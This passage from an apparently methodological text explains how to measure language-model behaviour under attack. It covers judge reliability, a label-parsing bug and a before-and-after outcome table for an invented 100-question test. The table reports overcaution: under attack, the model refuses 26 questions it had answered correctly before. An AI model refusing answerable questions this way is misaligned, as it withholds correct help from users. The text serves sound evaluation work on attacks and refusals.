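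Judging whether a response stays on topic seems easier, at least for ordinary conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a researcher compared pairs of responses and agreed with the judge's on-topic verdict in 75 of 80 cases. Abstentions were harder to judge in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), where a judge and a person disagreed in 16% of cases. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the judge labelled the response an abstention, which is too even a split to show a bias.

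Human labels can also be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed summaries where language models' labels differed from the original human ones. They often agreed with the models, particularly when a model's output included its reasoning and pointed to the relevant text. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, although a persuasive explanation could also have swayed the reviewers.

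Some errors come from the software that reads the judge's verdicts. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT", so it recorded every wrong answer as right and gave a very small model 100% accuracy. The researchers noticed the error because they had read some of the wrong answers themselves.

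Missing labels are a less obvious source of error. The judge in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) returned an empty label for 5% of 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted these as incorrect. This has little effect on comparisons between conditions if the share of empty labels is the same in each. But suppose an attack raises that share from 5% to 15%, while 60% of the labelled responses are correct with or without the attack. Measured accuracy would fall from 57% to 51% even if the model's answers were no worse.

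### A before-and-after table

A team can avoid many of these problems by giving every response exactly one label and showing how the labels change under attack. The table below does this for the invented test of 100 questions. Each row takes the questions that had the same outcome before the attack and shows their outcomes under attack.

| Before the attack | Correct | Invented | Refused | Off-task | Total before |
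|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 31 | 6 | 26 | 9 | 72 |
| **Invented** | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| **Refused** | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| **Off-task** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total under attack** | 33 | 15 | 40 | 12 | 100 |

Invented answers fell from 20 to 15, but seven of the 15 were new, including six on questions the model had answered correctly before. Of the 36 new refusals, 26 replaced correct answers and only nine replaced invented ones. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) estimates how many abstentions are unnecessary by counting refusals like those 26, where the model answered the question correctly before a change and refused it afterward.

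The table also gives a performance drop rate of 54% (39 ÷ 72) and, among questions first answered correctly, an attack success rate of 57% (41 ÷ 72).

A real study would need more categories, such as broken format, near-empty output, soft failure and missing label. It would also need a rule, set in advance, for classifying responses that fit two categories. Any questions the text doesn't answer would need a separate table, because refusing to answer them is correct. A second clean run in the same layout would show how much the rates vary by chance.
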